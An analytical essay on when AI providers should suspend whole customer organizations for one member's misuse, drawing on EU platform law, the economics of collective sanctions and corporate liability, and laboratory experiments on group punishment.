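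The first three factors are the count, the rate and the severity, so a platform that follows Article 23 cannot rely on only one of the rules compared above. Intention is harder to apply to an organization, because an employee may have meant to commit a crime while the employer meant to prevent one. The article does not specify whose intention counts when they share an account.

Most use of AI models by companies probably falls outside Article 23, because neither a private conversation with a chatbot nor a request that a company's software sends through an API spreads anything to the public. Article 17 could reach further, because a chatbot that saves conversation histories stores information for its users. That argument is weaker for an API customer whose prompts the provider does not keep. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that "some aspects"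 of Claude.ai fall under the act, but the report's overview does not list them. Features for sharing a conversation publicly are an obvious candidate. Anthropic says its system for the covered services includes action against whole accounts.

Even where the act applies, it fits collective sanctions awkwardly. Article 17 deals with restrictions based on information that the user provided. When a provider suspends 60 people over one person's prompts, 59 of them provided nothing objectionable. If the organization counts as the user, only the organization is given the reasons. If each employee counts as a user, the provider has to explain to 59 people why they lost their accounts over a colleague's conduct, and a detailed explanation could expose that colleague.

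Another EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, was written for business customers. It requires online marketplaces, app stores and similar services to give a business specific reasons before or when they suspend it. They must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether, though there are exceptions, including for repeated violations of their terms. Larger services must also run a complaints system. But the regulation protects only businesses that use a service to reach consumers. A tutoring company that offered its app to the public through a chatbot's app store might qualify, but not if it only bought access to the model through an API. A company that gives its staff a chatbot for their own work would not qualify either.

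Even this limited protection may soon disappear. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) justifies the repeal on the grounds that newer laws have made some of the older platform rules obsolete. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its agreed position on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The regulation was still in force then, because a repeal also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

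Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the repeal would create a problem for the Digital Markets Act. That law, which restrains the largest platforms, borrows definitions from the 2019 regulation. Under the proposal, provisions that other laws refer to would stay in force until legislators amend those references, or until the end of 2032 at the latest, according to *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* on BILL, an automated tracker of EU legislation. That extension would not help a company that buys AI access for its own staff. The company's right to notice, reasons and an appeal depends mainly on its contract with the provider.

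## Why would a threat to the whole organization make it police its members?

In the 2003 article *Collective Sanctions*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that a penalty can be justified even when it falls on group members whom nobody blames, because they are well placed to "identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" and the threat gives them a reason to do it. Liptak's *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?* quotes this argument and gives the example of Pakistani soldiers who threatened to demolish houses in a town unless its tribal elders handed over 72 men wanted for sheltering members of Al Qaeda. The soldiers could not easily find the men themselves, but the elders presumably knew where many of them were.

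An AI provider faces a similar problem, though the stakes are much lower. It can read a request for code that breaks into a network, but it can't tell that the request came from a new accountant whose job doesn't involve testing networks. The accountant's manager could find out by asking. The firm can also restrict who uses the model, or discipline or dismiss the accountant, while the provider can only take away access.

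Chapkovski's *Strike one hundred to educate one* treats members' knowledge of one another and their control over one another as separate arguments for collective sanctions. Members may punish the offender themselves, or just identify the offender and leave the punishment to the outsider. Identification would often be enough for an AI provider, because it can block a single user once it knows who the offender is.

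Collective sanctions can also work without policing, if potential offenders behave well to spare the others. *Criminal conflict as collective punishment*, Nakao and Chai's study of violence between ethnic and tribal groups, notes that a penalty on the people around a culprit can hurt the culprit more than a direct one. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* argues that delegated policing explains only a small part of the city's collective punishments, most of which aimed to deter the offender directly. But this kind of deterrence requires strong ties between the offender and the others who are punished. Few employees care as much about their colleagues' access to a chatbot as they do about their families, so the case for sanctioning an AI customer depends mainly on policing.

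### What it costs members to police each other

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed a formal theory of policing within groups in *Collective Sanctions and Compliance Norms* (1990). If a whole group is punished for one member's violation, every member has a reason to press the others to comply, even if each would privately like to break the rule. However, members can also unite against the enforcer. If obeying the rule would burden them more than the penalty is likely to, they may shield offenders and put pressure on anyone who cooperates with the enforcer.

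*Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* reports a related result from computer simulations, in which incentives for individuals to work for the common good sometimes led groups to enforce norms that opposed it. Something similar could happen at a security company whose legitimate work keeps triggering a provider's filters. Its engineers might circulate a list of phrasings that the filters miss, which would protect the company from suspension but also help an engineer who was planning a crime.

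Even a group that wants to comply must spend effort disciplining its members. Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, model a group whose members each take an action and then go through rounds of checking. In the first round, each member checks one neighbor and punishes that neighbor if the evidence looks bad. Members would rather skip this work, so in the next round they check whether their neighbors did their checking. The group decides how likely another round is. If another round is too unlikely, members won't check. If it is too likely, the group wastes effort and punishes more people by mistake, because the evidence sometimes points to a member who did nothing wrong.

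Suppose that a check costs a member $10, a punishment costs the member $100, and skipping a check raises the chance of bad evidence against the member from 10% to 50%. The member then has a financial reason to check only if the chance of another round is at least 25%, because 0.25 × 0.4 × $100 equals the $10 saved by skipping. If the evidence were so poor that skipping raised the chance by only five percentage points, skipping would add just $5 to the expected punishment even if another round were certain. The system would then fail, because members would save more by skipping checks than they expected to lose.

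Levine and Modica find that even very large groups can get everyone to contribute if the shared benefit is large enough and members can discipline each other. Without that discipline, only small groups can. Members' checks on each other can be informal, more like gossip than an audit. Most firms have a simpler option and pay a manager or a security team to do the checking. Peer discipline matters more where nobody is really in charge, as when a dozen graduate students share one API key.

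### A simple model of the firm's decision

Suppose a firm can pay *m* for a year of monitoring. The chance that someone at the firm misuses the model that year is *a* without monitoring and *b* with it. If misuse happens, the provider suspends the firm with probability *q*, and the suspension costs the firm *V*. The firm then expects to lose *qaV* if it does nothing, and *qbV* + *m* if it monitors. Monitoring is worthwhile for the firm if

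*q*(*a* − *b*)*V* > *m*

As an invented example, if *a* is 10%, *b* is 4%, *q* is 50% and *V* is $1 million, monitoring reduces the firm's expected loss from $50,000 to $20,000, so the firm will spend up to $30,000 on it. A firm whose staff had only a 1% chance of misusing the model would spend at most $5,000, even on monitoring that prevented all misuse.

If the provider blocks only the individual user, *V* is close to zero and the threat gives the firm almost no reason to monitor. The firm may have other reasons, since an employee's crimes can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Still, using a safety identifier to block only the offender protects innocent colleagues but also lets the firm leave the policing to the provider.

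A provider can also make the threat too strong. If each case of misuse does $200,000 of harm to outsiders, cutting its probability by six percentage points saves them an expected $12,000, so a firm that spends $30,000 to do this spends too much. The standard economic answer, which goes back to Becker, is to set the expected penalty equal to the harm. In this example the expected penalty for each case of misuse is $500,000, well above the harm. When misuse could kill thousands of people, the harm is so large that overspending is hardly a concern.

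### Why a harsher penalty can mean less monitoring

In the simple model, a larger penalty always makes the firm willing to spend more on policing its members. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, show that this can be untrue when the penalty destroys the firm. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm convicted in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents related to the energy company Enron. The fine was only $500,000, but US rules barred convicted accounting firms from auditing publicly traded companies. The firm went out of business, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

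A threat to the whole firm can give it less reason to monitor its staff than many people assume, because a firm can only be destroyed once. If one offense is likely to destroy it anyway, it gains little by preventing the others. Hamdani and Klement illustrate this with a firm that has assets of 100 and two employees, who will both commit fraud unless the firm stops them. The government catches every fraud. Moderate monitoring has a 20% chance of stopping each employee, and extensive monitoring has a 50% chance.

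| Penalty | Expected loss, moderate monitoring | Expected loss, extensive monitoring | What extensive monitoring saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm loses everything after any fraud | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| A fine of 50 for each fraud | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| The firm loses everything only if both employees commit fraud | 64 | 25 | 39 |

The harshest rule gives the firm the weakest reason to improve its monitoring. If the better monitoring cost 35, the firm would pay for it only under the most lenient rule.

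The effect can be much larger in a big organization. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees independently has a 0.5% chance of misusing the model in a year. Monitoring that halves this chance reduces the expected number of offenders from 5 to 2.5. But the chance of having at least one offender falls only from 99.3% to 91.8%, so a company that will lose access after a single case gains little from the monitoring. If the provider acted only when at least five people had misused the model, the same monitoring would reduce the company's risk of losing access from 56% to 11%.

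OpenAI's rule about repeated high-risk requests is lenient in a similar way, but one person can send all of those requests. To get the full effect, a provider would have to count how many different people send them, which is difficult unless the customer provides identifiers. A threshold of five people would also be reckless for requests about weapons. Hamdani and Klement point out that under a lenient threshold, someone who expects all their colleagues to behave can offend without putting the firm at risk.

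Most sanctions on AI customers are much milder than the destruction of Arthur Andersen. A firm that loses access to a model for a week could lose it again, so it still has a reason to prevent more misuse. A permanent ban is closer to Hamdani and Klement's example. So was the 2018 US export ban that threatened the survival of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company.

### When monitoring exposes the firm

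The simple model also assumes that monitoring does not affect the provider's chance of discovering misuse. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) challenged this assumption for corporate crime. Monitoring prevents some offenses, but it also makes the remaining ones easier to detect. A firm that is liable for every detected offense may therefore prefer not to monitor.

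If monitoring raises the probability of suspension after misuse from *q* to *q*′, the firm gains only if

(*qa* − *q*′*b*)*V* > *m*

In the earlier example, suppose monitoring raises the probability that misuse leads to suspension from 50% to 90%. The firm's expected loss then falls from $50,000 to $36,000, so the most it will spend on monitoring drops from $30,000 to $14,000. If monitoring makes suspension certain and only reduces the chance of misuse to 6%, the expected loss rises to $60,000, and the firm would be $10,000 worse off even if the monitoring were free. In general, monitoring lowers the expected loss only if it reduces misuse by a larger factor than it raises the probability that misuse leads to suspension, so if it doubles that probability, it must cut misuse by more than half.

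Arlen's objection is probably weaker for AI models than for most corporate crime. Prosecutors investigating fraud often depend on a company's own emails and records, whereas every request to a model passes through the provider's or a cloud company's systems. A firm's monitoring may therefore add little to what the provider can already see. But it could add a lot if the provider doesn't keep the prompts, or if each request looks innocent to someone who doesn't know the employee's job.

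A firm's records can also show that its managers knew about the misuse. Hamdani and Klement warn that a rule punishing firms only when senior executives are involved would encourage those executives to avoid finding out. A provider runs the same risk if it is more lenient with firms that didn't know about misuse. When Google asks a suspended customer whether the behavior was intentional, a manager who never opened the logs can truthfully say they didn't know about it.

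### Credit for firms that report their own members

A provider can counter this incentive by reducing the penalty for firms that look for misuse and report what they find. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability, under which a firm pays for every offense by its employees, with rules that reduce the firm's liability if it has a compliance program or reports offenses to the government.

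A large enough reduction can make monitoring worthwhile. In the case where monitoring left the firm $10,000 worse off, suppose the provider cuts the cost of a reported violation from $1 million to $100,000, perhaps by suspending the firm for a few hours instead of a week. With monitoring, the firm now expects to lose 6% of $100,000, or $6,000. Without it, the expected loss is still $50,000. The firm will therefore spend up to $44,000 on monitoring.

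The firm also needs a reason to report what it finds. If the penalty is $1 million and the provider has a 50% chance of discovering a hidden violation, hiding it costs the firm $500,000 on average, so the firm will report only if reporting costs less. More generally, the percentage discount for reporting has to exceed the chance that the violation would otherwise stay hidden. But if the provider waived the whole penalty for reported violations, a firm that reported them all would have no reason to prevent them.

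The US government now offers this kind of credit in nearly all corporate criminal cases. Under the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its gains from the misconduct and compensate victims. A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but doesn't qualify normally gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the usual range. For other companies, prosecutors decide case by case.

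Cooley's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) explains that to qualify under the policy, a company must report misconduct promptly, before the Department of Justice learns of it independently. If a whistleblower from the company reaches the department first, the company can still qualify by reporting within a 120-day window, according to the National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026). When the department announced the policy in March 2026, it said self-reporting would help it pursue the individuals responsible.

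An AI provider could adopt similar rules. It could promise not to suspend a tutoring company that notices a student asking about chemical weapons, removes the student and tells the provider. If the company finds the student only after the provider's warning, it might face closer checks for a while. If it ignores the warning, it would lose access. OpenAI's usual practice of allowing seven days to stop high-risk requests already works somewhat like the second of these rules.

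A provider should probably be more flexible than the Justice Department about timing. Its filters will often flag the requests before anyone at the company notices them, so rewarding only companies that report first would help very few of them. A later report can still be valuable because the company may know who the student is, whether they have other accounts and whether they did anything with the answers, none of which the provider can easily learn from the requests.

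Credit for reporting also gives a guilty company a reason to blame someone else. Managers who ordered the misuse could name a junior employee, close that person's account and continue through another account. The provider can test the company's story by asking for logs that match the times of the flagged requests and watching whether similar requests continue. It should be more skeptical of written policies and training courses, which a company can adopt without monitoring its employees. Arlen opposes letting companies escape criminal liability by having a compliance program, but supports agreements that defer or avoid prosecution, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

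### Where the threat loses its force

The person who misuses the model usually bears little of the organization's loss. Even if a firm's 100 employees shared a $1 million loss equally, the culprit would lose only $10,000 and could gain far more from a successful fraud.

Owning a large part of the firm doesn't always solve this problem. Hamdani and Klement imagine two lawyers, John and Elizabeth, who each own half of a firm worth 160. Any offense has a 90% chance of destroying the firm. John could gain 30 by writing an illegal tax opinion. If Elizabeth is honest, the offense costs John 72 on average, so he won't do it. But if John expects Elizabeth to break the law anyway, the firm will probably collapse whatever he does. His own offense then adds only 7.2 to his expected loss, so he goes ahead.

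The threat to the organization therefore has to become a threat to the individual. A firm can impose a serious penalty by dismissing an employee. A university can discipline a student, although probably more slowly. A company with a public app may only be able to close a user's account, and the user may be able to open another in a few minutes. Arlen (2012) concludes in *Corporate Criminal Liability* that the best deterrence of corporate crime generally requires penalties for both the individual and the company. An AI provider that suspends a firm should likewise block the culprit, who may otherwise continue with a personal account.

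Customers can also switch to another provider, as Belo had prepared to do. If the firm in the example could move to a competitor's model in a day for $20,000, *V* would fall to $20,000 and the firm would spend at most $600 on monitoring. The threat is strongest for customers that have built their products around one model or hold special approvals, and they may not be the customers most likely to misuse the model.

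Small customers may be unable to afford formal monitoring. With the same probabilities, a firm that would lose $50,000 in a suspension would spend only $1,500 a year, which wouldn't pay for much of anyone's time. Ten people in one office may not need it, because they already know roughly what the others are doing, but two founders who run an app for 50,000 strangers don't know what their users are doing. A provider can make monitoring cheaper, for example by sending alerts that point to the specific requests it found suspicious.

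Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy, which the model leaves out because *m* includes only what the firm pays. Employees ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and disputes with their managers, and those managers might now read the logs. Dillbary and Miceli complain that the few articles on collective liability praise it for making people monitor each other but mostly ignore its drawbacks. An employee who dislikes being watched can move to a personal account, where the firm can't see what they do and suspending the firm has no effect. A firm could reduce this problem by keeping its logs sealed until the provider flags a request, and then opening only the records for that request. It would catch fewer people before the provider did, but it could still identify the person responsible.

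## When is punishing everyone better than searching for the one responsible?

Sometimes nobody inside an organization will identify the offender. The provider then has to either investigate until it has a likely suspect or penalize everyone. *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) compares these options mathematically. In its model, one person in a group of *n* has committed an offense, and the enforcer knows the group but not the person. The enforcer can either pay for a search and fine a single suspect, who is guilty with probability *p*, or skip the search and fine all *n* members the same amount.

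The answer depends on what the penalty is for. Miceli and Segerson first assume that the aim is fairness, by which they mean a penalty that fits an offense already committed. They write *B*(*F*) for the social benefit of fining the true offender an amount *F*. This benefit rises until the fine fits the offense and then falls, because an excessive fine is unfair too. The social cost of each dollar that an innocent person pays is σ (sigma), and the search costs *c*. The net benefits are:

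Fining one suspect: *pB*(*F*) − (1 − *p*)σ*F* − *c*

Fining the whole group: *B*(*F*) − (*n* − 1)σ*F*

The group fine always punishes the offender and needs no investigation, but *n* − 1 innocent people pay it too. The enforcer sets the fine at the level with the highest net benefit.

### A group of five

As an invented example, suppose the group has five members, σ is 0.5, and *B*(*F*) = 10*F* − *F*²/2, so that a fine of 10 fits the offense best. If the enforcer fines everyone, fining the four innocent members adds a cost of 4 × 0.5 × *F*, or 2*F*. The net benefit is then 8*F* − *F*²/2, which is highest at a fine of 8.

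| Strategy | Best fine | Net benefit before search costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine all five | 8 | 32 |
| Fine one member at random (*p* = 20%) | 8 | 6.4 |
| Search and be right 60% of the time | 9.7 | 28 |
| Search and be right 80% of the time | 9.9 | 39 |

The 80% search is better than the group fine if it costs less than 7. The 60% search is worse than the fine even if it is free. With these numbers, a free search has to find the right person about 67% of the time to be worth doing.

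Miceli and Segerson show that if fining one of *n* people at random does any good, fining all of them does *n* times as much. In a group of five, for example, fining one random member produces a fifth of the benefit of fining all five.

Group fines quickly become indefensible as groups grow. The agricultural company that lost access to Claude had 110 users. If only one of them were an offender, a group fine would fall on 109 innocent people. The first dollar of the fine brings a benefit of 10 and costs 109σ, so no group fine is worthwhile unless σ is below about 0.09. If σ stays at 0.5, the largest group worth fining has 20 members. Searching may not be better in a larger group, though, because finding one person among 110 usually costs more than finding one among five.

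Setting σ to 0.5 also gives wrongful fines little weight. Some small fine would then be worthwhile even for a suspect who was only 5% likely to be guilty, which few people would accept.

### Why the answer changes when the aim is deterrence

Miceli and Segerson find that a group fine can be better than an individual fine when the aim is a fitting penalty and detection is poor. When the aim is deterrence, the group fine never does better, a conclusion they keep in the published version (Miceli and Segerson 2007). These results are the opposite of what one might expect, since group punishment threatens more people but seems less fair.

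A potential offender cares about the expected fine, which the enforcer can keep constant by fining fewer people a larger amount each. Suppose the enforcer wants a potential offender in a group of five to expect a fine of $100.

| Strategy | Fine | What the offender expects to pay | What innocent people pay on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine all five | $100 each | $100 | $400 |
| Fine one member at random | $500 | $100 | $400 |
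| Search and be right 80% of the time | $125 | $100 | $25 |

The first two strategies are equally good. The search spares innocent people $375 for each offense, which is worth $187.50 if σ is 0.5. In that case, the enforcer should search if the search costs less than $187.50. If it costs more, the enforcer can pick someone at random and do no worse than by fining everyone.

Scaling up the fine doesn't work when the penalty has to fit the offense. In the fairness example, replacing a fine of 8 on each member with a fine of 40 on one member would be far too harsh even if that person were guilty, since *B*(40) is −400.

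Miceli and Segerson think their results help explain why group punishment was more common in ancient societies, which had poor means of detection and often punished for revenge. Under the Code of Hammurabi, for instance, a robbery victim who couldn't identify the thief could claim compensation from the city. They offer such cases as illustrations and do not test their model against data.

### When the penalty can't go any higher

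The deterrence result assumes that the enforcer can set a fine of any size. A provider that has taken away an employee's access can increase the penalty only by making the suspension longer. The extra time adds little punishment for someone who has switched to another model after a week.

Dillbary and Miceli let the enforcer choose how many people to punish, and show that group punishment can be the best deterrent when individual penalties are limited. If one of 200 protesters breaks a shop window and causes $500 of damage, the police could fine all 200 protesters $500 each, fine 50 at random $2,000 each, or fine one at random $100,000. Each protester's expected fine is $500 in every case. But if nobody can pay more than $2,000, the police have to fine at least 50 people to keep it at $500. If nobody can pay more than $400, even fining all 200 deters too little.

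An employee's access to a model might be worth $1,000 to them, and a particular misuse might earn them $700. If the provider suspends only the person responsible and finds them 60% of the time, the employee expects to lose $600 and goes ahead. If the provider suspends the whole firm whenever misuse occurs, the employee is certain to lose $1,000 and doesn't go ahead. But neither policy will deter someone who stands to gain $5,000 and has only their access to lose.

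The protest example ignores the cost to innocent people. *Reformulating Detection in the Economic Model of Crime* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2025) includes that cost in its proofs and finds that the enforcer should either punish one person or impose the maximum penalty on a group, but never give a mild penalty to many people. An enforcer with 50 suspects could drop the 25 least likely and double the penalty for the others. The total punishment would stay about the same, but the chance of including the offender would fall by less than half, so the offender would expect a larger penalty. By this reasoning, a provider thinking of slowing down service for a whole department for two weeks should first consider slowing it for a month for the half more likely to include the offender.

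### A suspension isn't a fine

A fine transfers money to someone else, but when a firm loses access to a model, nobody receives the work its staff couldn't do. Miceli and Segerson extend their model to such penalties by adding a social cost for every person punished, including the offender. They conclude that this leaves their general results essentially unchanged, but it can greatly affect a particular case. If each dollar of lost work in the group of five counts as an extra dollar of social cost, the net benefit of punishing everyone falls from 32 to 4.5. The 60% search, which previously did worse than punishing everyone, now yields 19 before search costs. A free search now has to be right only about 30% of the time to do better than punishing everyone.

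A simpler version of the model in Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, fits suspensions better because the penalty has a fixed size. Punishing the offender brings a benefit *B*, and each innocent person punished costs *k*. The net benefits are then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*k* − *c* for punishing one suspect and *B* − (*n* − 1)*k* for punishing the group. If *k* is zero, group punishment always wins unless a free search is never wrong. As *k* rises, punishing one suspect eventually becomes better, which happens when

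*k* > [(1 − *p*)*B* + *c*] / (*n* − 2 + *p*)

Suppose a firm of 100 people has one offender, suspending the offender for a week is worth $50,000 to society, and the provider can find the right person 80% of the time at no cost. The formula gives a threshold of about $101. If the suspension costs each innocent employee more than that, the provider should suspend only its suspect.

The provider may use the wrong value of *k*, however. Dillbary and Miceli warn that enforcers often discount or ignore the harm to innocent people, even when their aim is deterrence. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2003, a police officer found drugs in a car with three people in it and threatened to arrest them all unless one of them admitted to owning the drugs. Nobody did, so the officer arrested all three. One of them, Pringle, confessed later that day, and the police released the other two. Dillbary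 and Miceli point out that the officer could have waited for a forensic expert to check for fingerprints. Arresting everyone was easier for the officer, who didn't suffer from the arrests. The court held that the arrest was legal.

Dillbary and Miceli list the revocation of a license as a penalty that costs nothing to impose. Suspending an AI customer is similar because the provider only has to change a setting. Suppose the provider loses $5 in fees for each suspended employee, while each employee loses $200 worth of work. With the 80% search, $5 is below the threshold of $101 and $200 is above it. A provider that counted only its own fees would therefore suspend the whole firm, even though suspending one suspect would be better for society. This assumes that the provider cares fully about the harm the offender does to outsiders. It may care less, or it may worry about bad publicity or losing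 the customer for good, and any of these would make it less eager to suspend the firm.

### When members can name the offender

The basic model leaves out internal policing, but Miceli and Segerson also consider a group that might hand over the offender. Suppose the threat to fine all five members has a 50% chance of making them hand over the offender, whom the enforcer then fines 10, the best amount. The average benefit of threatening the group rises from 32 to 41, which is more than a search that is right 80% of the time would yield, even if it were free. A free search would now have to be right about 84% of the time to do better.

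The threat of collective punishment gives the group a reason to hand over somebody, but not necessarily the guilty person. Miceli and Segerson note that without independent evidence, the result may be no better than punishing a member at random. Dillbary argues in *The Case Against Collective Liability* (2021) that the threat can even lead people who know the culprit to keep quiet or agree on a lie. An AI provider can at least check an accusation against the flagged requests.

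Miceli expects the threat of collective punishment to work best on groups of moderate size whose members don't stay together for long. In a large group, the offender can remain anonymous, and members leave finding them to others. In a small group, members may be too loyal to report a friend. A class of 30 students using a model for one term might fit the theory better than a three-person startup or a company of 10,000.

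The threat of group punishment could also lead the offender to confess. Miceli describes an idea from the legal scholar Saul Levmore, in which a court threatens each member of a group with a penalty larger than the harm. If the harm is $500 and everyone faces a $600 penalty, the culprit saves $100 by confessing and paying $500. A provider could similarly offer to restore a firm's access as soon as the culprit comes forward. But an employee who expects to be fired for confessing would be unlikely to do so just to restore colleagues' access. Levmore himself noted that the culprit may not believe the court will impose such a large penalty on innocent people.

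### When there are several offenders, or none

The model also assumes exactly one offender, who certainly belongs to the group. If two of the five members are guilty, fining everyone gives a net benefit of about 86, while two separate 80% searches give only 78, even if they are free. Collective sanctions therefore make more sense when the provider can tell that misuse is widespread in an organization.

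Searching can become better than punishing everyone when the offender might not be a member at all. If there is a 50% chance that a thief with a stolen API key sent the requests, the net benefit of fining all five members falls from 32 to 7.6. The benefit of the 60% search also falls, because half the time there is no guilty member, but at 12 before search costs, it is now higher than that of the group fine. A provider should therefore check for a stolen key before it penalizes a whole firm. The same calculation applies if there is a 50% chance that the filter was wrong and no misuse occurred.

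### As providers get better at telling users apart

Safety identifiers and individual logins should make searches cheaper and more accurate. The table uses the same firm of 100 employees, again with a free search and a $50,000 benefit from suspending the offender. It shows how much a suspension must cost each innocent employee before the provider should prefer to suspend one suspect rather than everyone.

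| Chance that the suspect is the offender | Cost to each innocent employee above which suspending one suspect is better |
|---|---|
| 60% | $203 |
| 80% | $101 |
| 95% | $25 |
| 99% | $5 |

At 99% accuracy, even a provider that counted only its own $5 in lost fees would have almost no reason to prefer suspending the firm. But that must be the accuracy of identifying the person, not just a login that several people share.

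Better information can also shrink the group. Suppose the provider can trace the requests to a workspace used by a team of ten, and a suspension costs each innocent person $200.

| Who loses access | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| All 100 employees | $30,200 |
| One suspect, with an 80% chance of being right | $39,960 |
| The team of ten | $48,200 |

Suspending the team is the best of the three options. Suspending the suspect alone would be better only if the provider were more than 96% sure it had the right person. A customer can therefore protect most of its staff by giving each team its own workspace, even if it never tells the provider who its users are.

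In both Miceli and Segerson's model and Dillbary and Miceli's, the difficulty of finding the offender depends on the group and on the enforcer's methods and spending. With AI models, it also depends on the customer, which decides whether to send user identifiers and how reliable they are. OpenAI's cybersecurity rule gives customers a reason to make searches easier, because an organization that sends no identifiers can be suspended as a whole. If most customers respond by sending reliable identifiers, OpenAI will seldom need to suspend a whole organization just because it can't find the offender. It might still want to threaten whole organizations with suspension so that firms keep supervising their own staff.

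## Do groups under a collective threat control their members?

Economists have used laboratory games to test whether collective sanctions make people police each other. These games let researchers see everyone who breaks a rule, including those who go unpunished. Chapkovski's 2021 experiment comes close to a direct test because it compares a fine on the offender alone with the same fine on everyone in the offender's group.

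The participants were 108 second- and third-year students at Columbia University, who played 15 rounds of a public-goods game in fixed groups of three. In each round, every student received 20 tokens, worth $1 in total, and decided how many to put into a group project. For each token in the project, all three members received half a token. Contributing a token cost the contributor half a token but made the group half a token richer. If everyone contributed everything, each student finished the round with 30 tokens. But a student could earn even more by keeping all 20 tokens while the others contributed theirs.

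The minimum contribution was 11 tokens, and a computer checked each group with a probability of one in three. Under individual sanctions, a student whom the computer caught contributing less than the minimum lost 7 tokens, or 35 cents. Under collective sanctions, all three students lost 7 tokens if even one fell short. In some groups, students could also punish each other at the end of the round by paying one token to take two from another member.

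| | Fine on the offender | Fine on the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Students can't punish each other | 8.2 tokens on average; 47% of contributions below the minimum | 8.1 tokens; 51% below |
| Students can punish each other | 11.4 tokens; 31% below | 10.0 tokens; 36% below |

Peer punishment raised contributions under both kinds of fine. Without peer punishment, the collective fine made no detectable difference to contributions, and with peer punishment, students contributed 1.3 tokens less under the collective fine than under the individual one. Chapkovski had expected the opposite, because a group that shares the fine has more reason to discipline its members.

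The 1.3-token gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Chapkovski's test gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. But the test appears to treat all 855 decisions as independent, although they came from 19 groups whose members reacted to each other for 15 rounds. Chapkovski's regressions account for repeated decisions by the same person, and in the simplest one, collective sanctions have no clear effect in either direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the collective fine failed to help than that it did harm.

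Differences between men and women need even more caution. Among students who could punish each other, women contributed an average of 12 tokens under the individual fine and 8 under the collective fine, while men contributed 10 and almost 15. The published averages imply that only eight men played under the collective fine with peer punishment, so two or three unusually cooperative groups could have produced the result. Chapkovski did not set out to study gender, and earlier research on the subject is inconsistent.

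After the game, the students rated the fairness of both kinds of fine, and a clear majority considered the collective one unfair. Students who thought their own rule was fairer contributed more. Chapkovski concludes that perceived unfairness explains much of the failure. That may be right, but because the survey came last, some students who had contributed little may have called the rule unfair to excuse themselves.

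### Was the threat strong enough?

The fine was too small to deter a selfish student under either rule. A student who contributed the minimum of 11 tokens lost 5.5 after getting their own share back, while the expected fine for contributing nothing was a third of 7 tokens, or about 2.3. The fine would have had to exceed 16.5 tokens for a selfish student to gain by complying. A firm that could lose a model it depends on has much more at stake than these students, who risked 35 cents.

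The collective fine also added little to the students' incentive to police each other. A student who got another member to contribute 11 tokens gained 5.5 tokens from the project whatever the rule on fines, and the collective fine could add at most another 2.3. In a firm, most employees gain nothing directly when a colleague refrains from misusing a model, so the threat of suspension may be their main reason to care. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that would appear in a firm.

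The experiment also left out the main reason an AI provider would want to punish a group, which is that the provider can't tell who the offender is. Chapkovski's computer identified every offender in a group it checked, at no cost. The students had no private knowledge to contribute, and because they were anonymous, they couldn't track a particular person from one round to the next.

### Experiments with other results

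In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), Duell, Mengel and colleagues gave participants much worse information. Members knew exactly how much their group had contributed in total but received only unreliable signals about each person. In this setting, collective punishment produced more cooperation than individual punishment or no punishment, provided that members had committed themselves to it in advance.

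Individual punishment is less attractive when information is poor because it sometimes punishes people who contributed. A collective penalty based on total contributions at least gives everyone a reason to contribute more. Consent also mattered, but Duell and colleagues found that neither the commitment nor the collective nature of the penalty was enough by itself. When members did not commit to a penalty, they contributed about as much as people who had no way to punish. Some groups that did commit may have been more cooperative to begin with, but that can't easily explain why the regime as a whole did better than the alternatives.

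A customer that accepts an AI provider's terms in a sense consents to the threat, but its employees usually don't. A dozen graduate students who agree to share an API key, knowing that one person's misuse could end access for all of them, are much closer to the people in this experiment than the staff of a company whose purchasing department accepted the terms.

Two older experiments that Chapkovski summarizes also had mixed results. In an unpublished 2007 study by Dickson, one of five group members could punish the others collectively. The punishment raised cooperation slightly and briefly when the punisher earned more from the group's success, and lowered it when the punisher's interests opposed the group's. Fatas and colleagues (2010) excluded one randomly chosen member from the shared earnings if the group's average contribution was too low. Participants considered this unfair, but it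 raised cooperation significantly.

Pollution is a natural subject for such experiments because a regulator can often measure the pollution in a river without knowing which factory it came from. In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpizar Rodriguez, Requate and Schram (2004) compared fining everyone with fining one participant at random, using Costa Rican coffee mill managers and students as participants. The two fines worked equally well, which fits Miceli and Segerson's conclusion about deterrence. Both led to the efficient outcome in most cases, but less often than theory predicted. But in *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*, neither fine brought participants to the efficient outcome, and people with experience of similar games reduced pollution even less.

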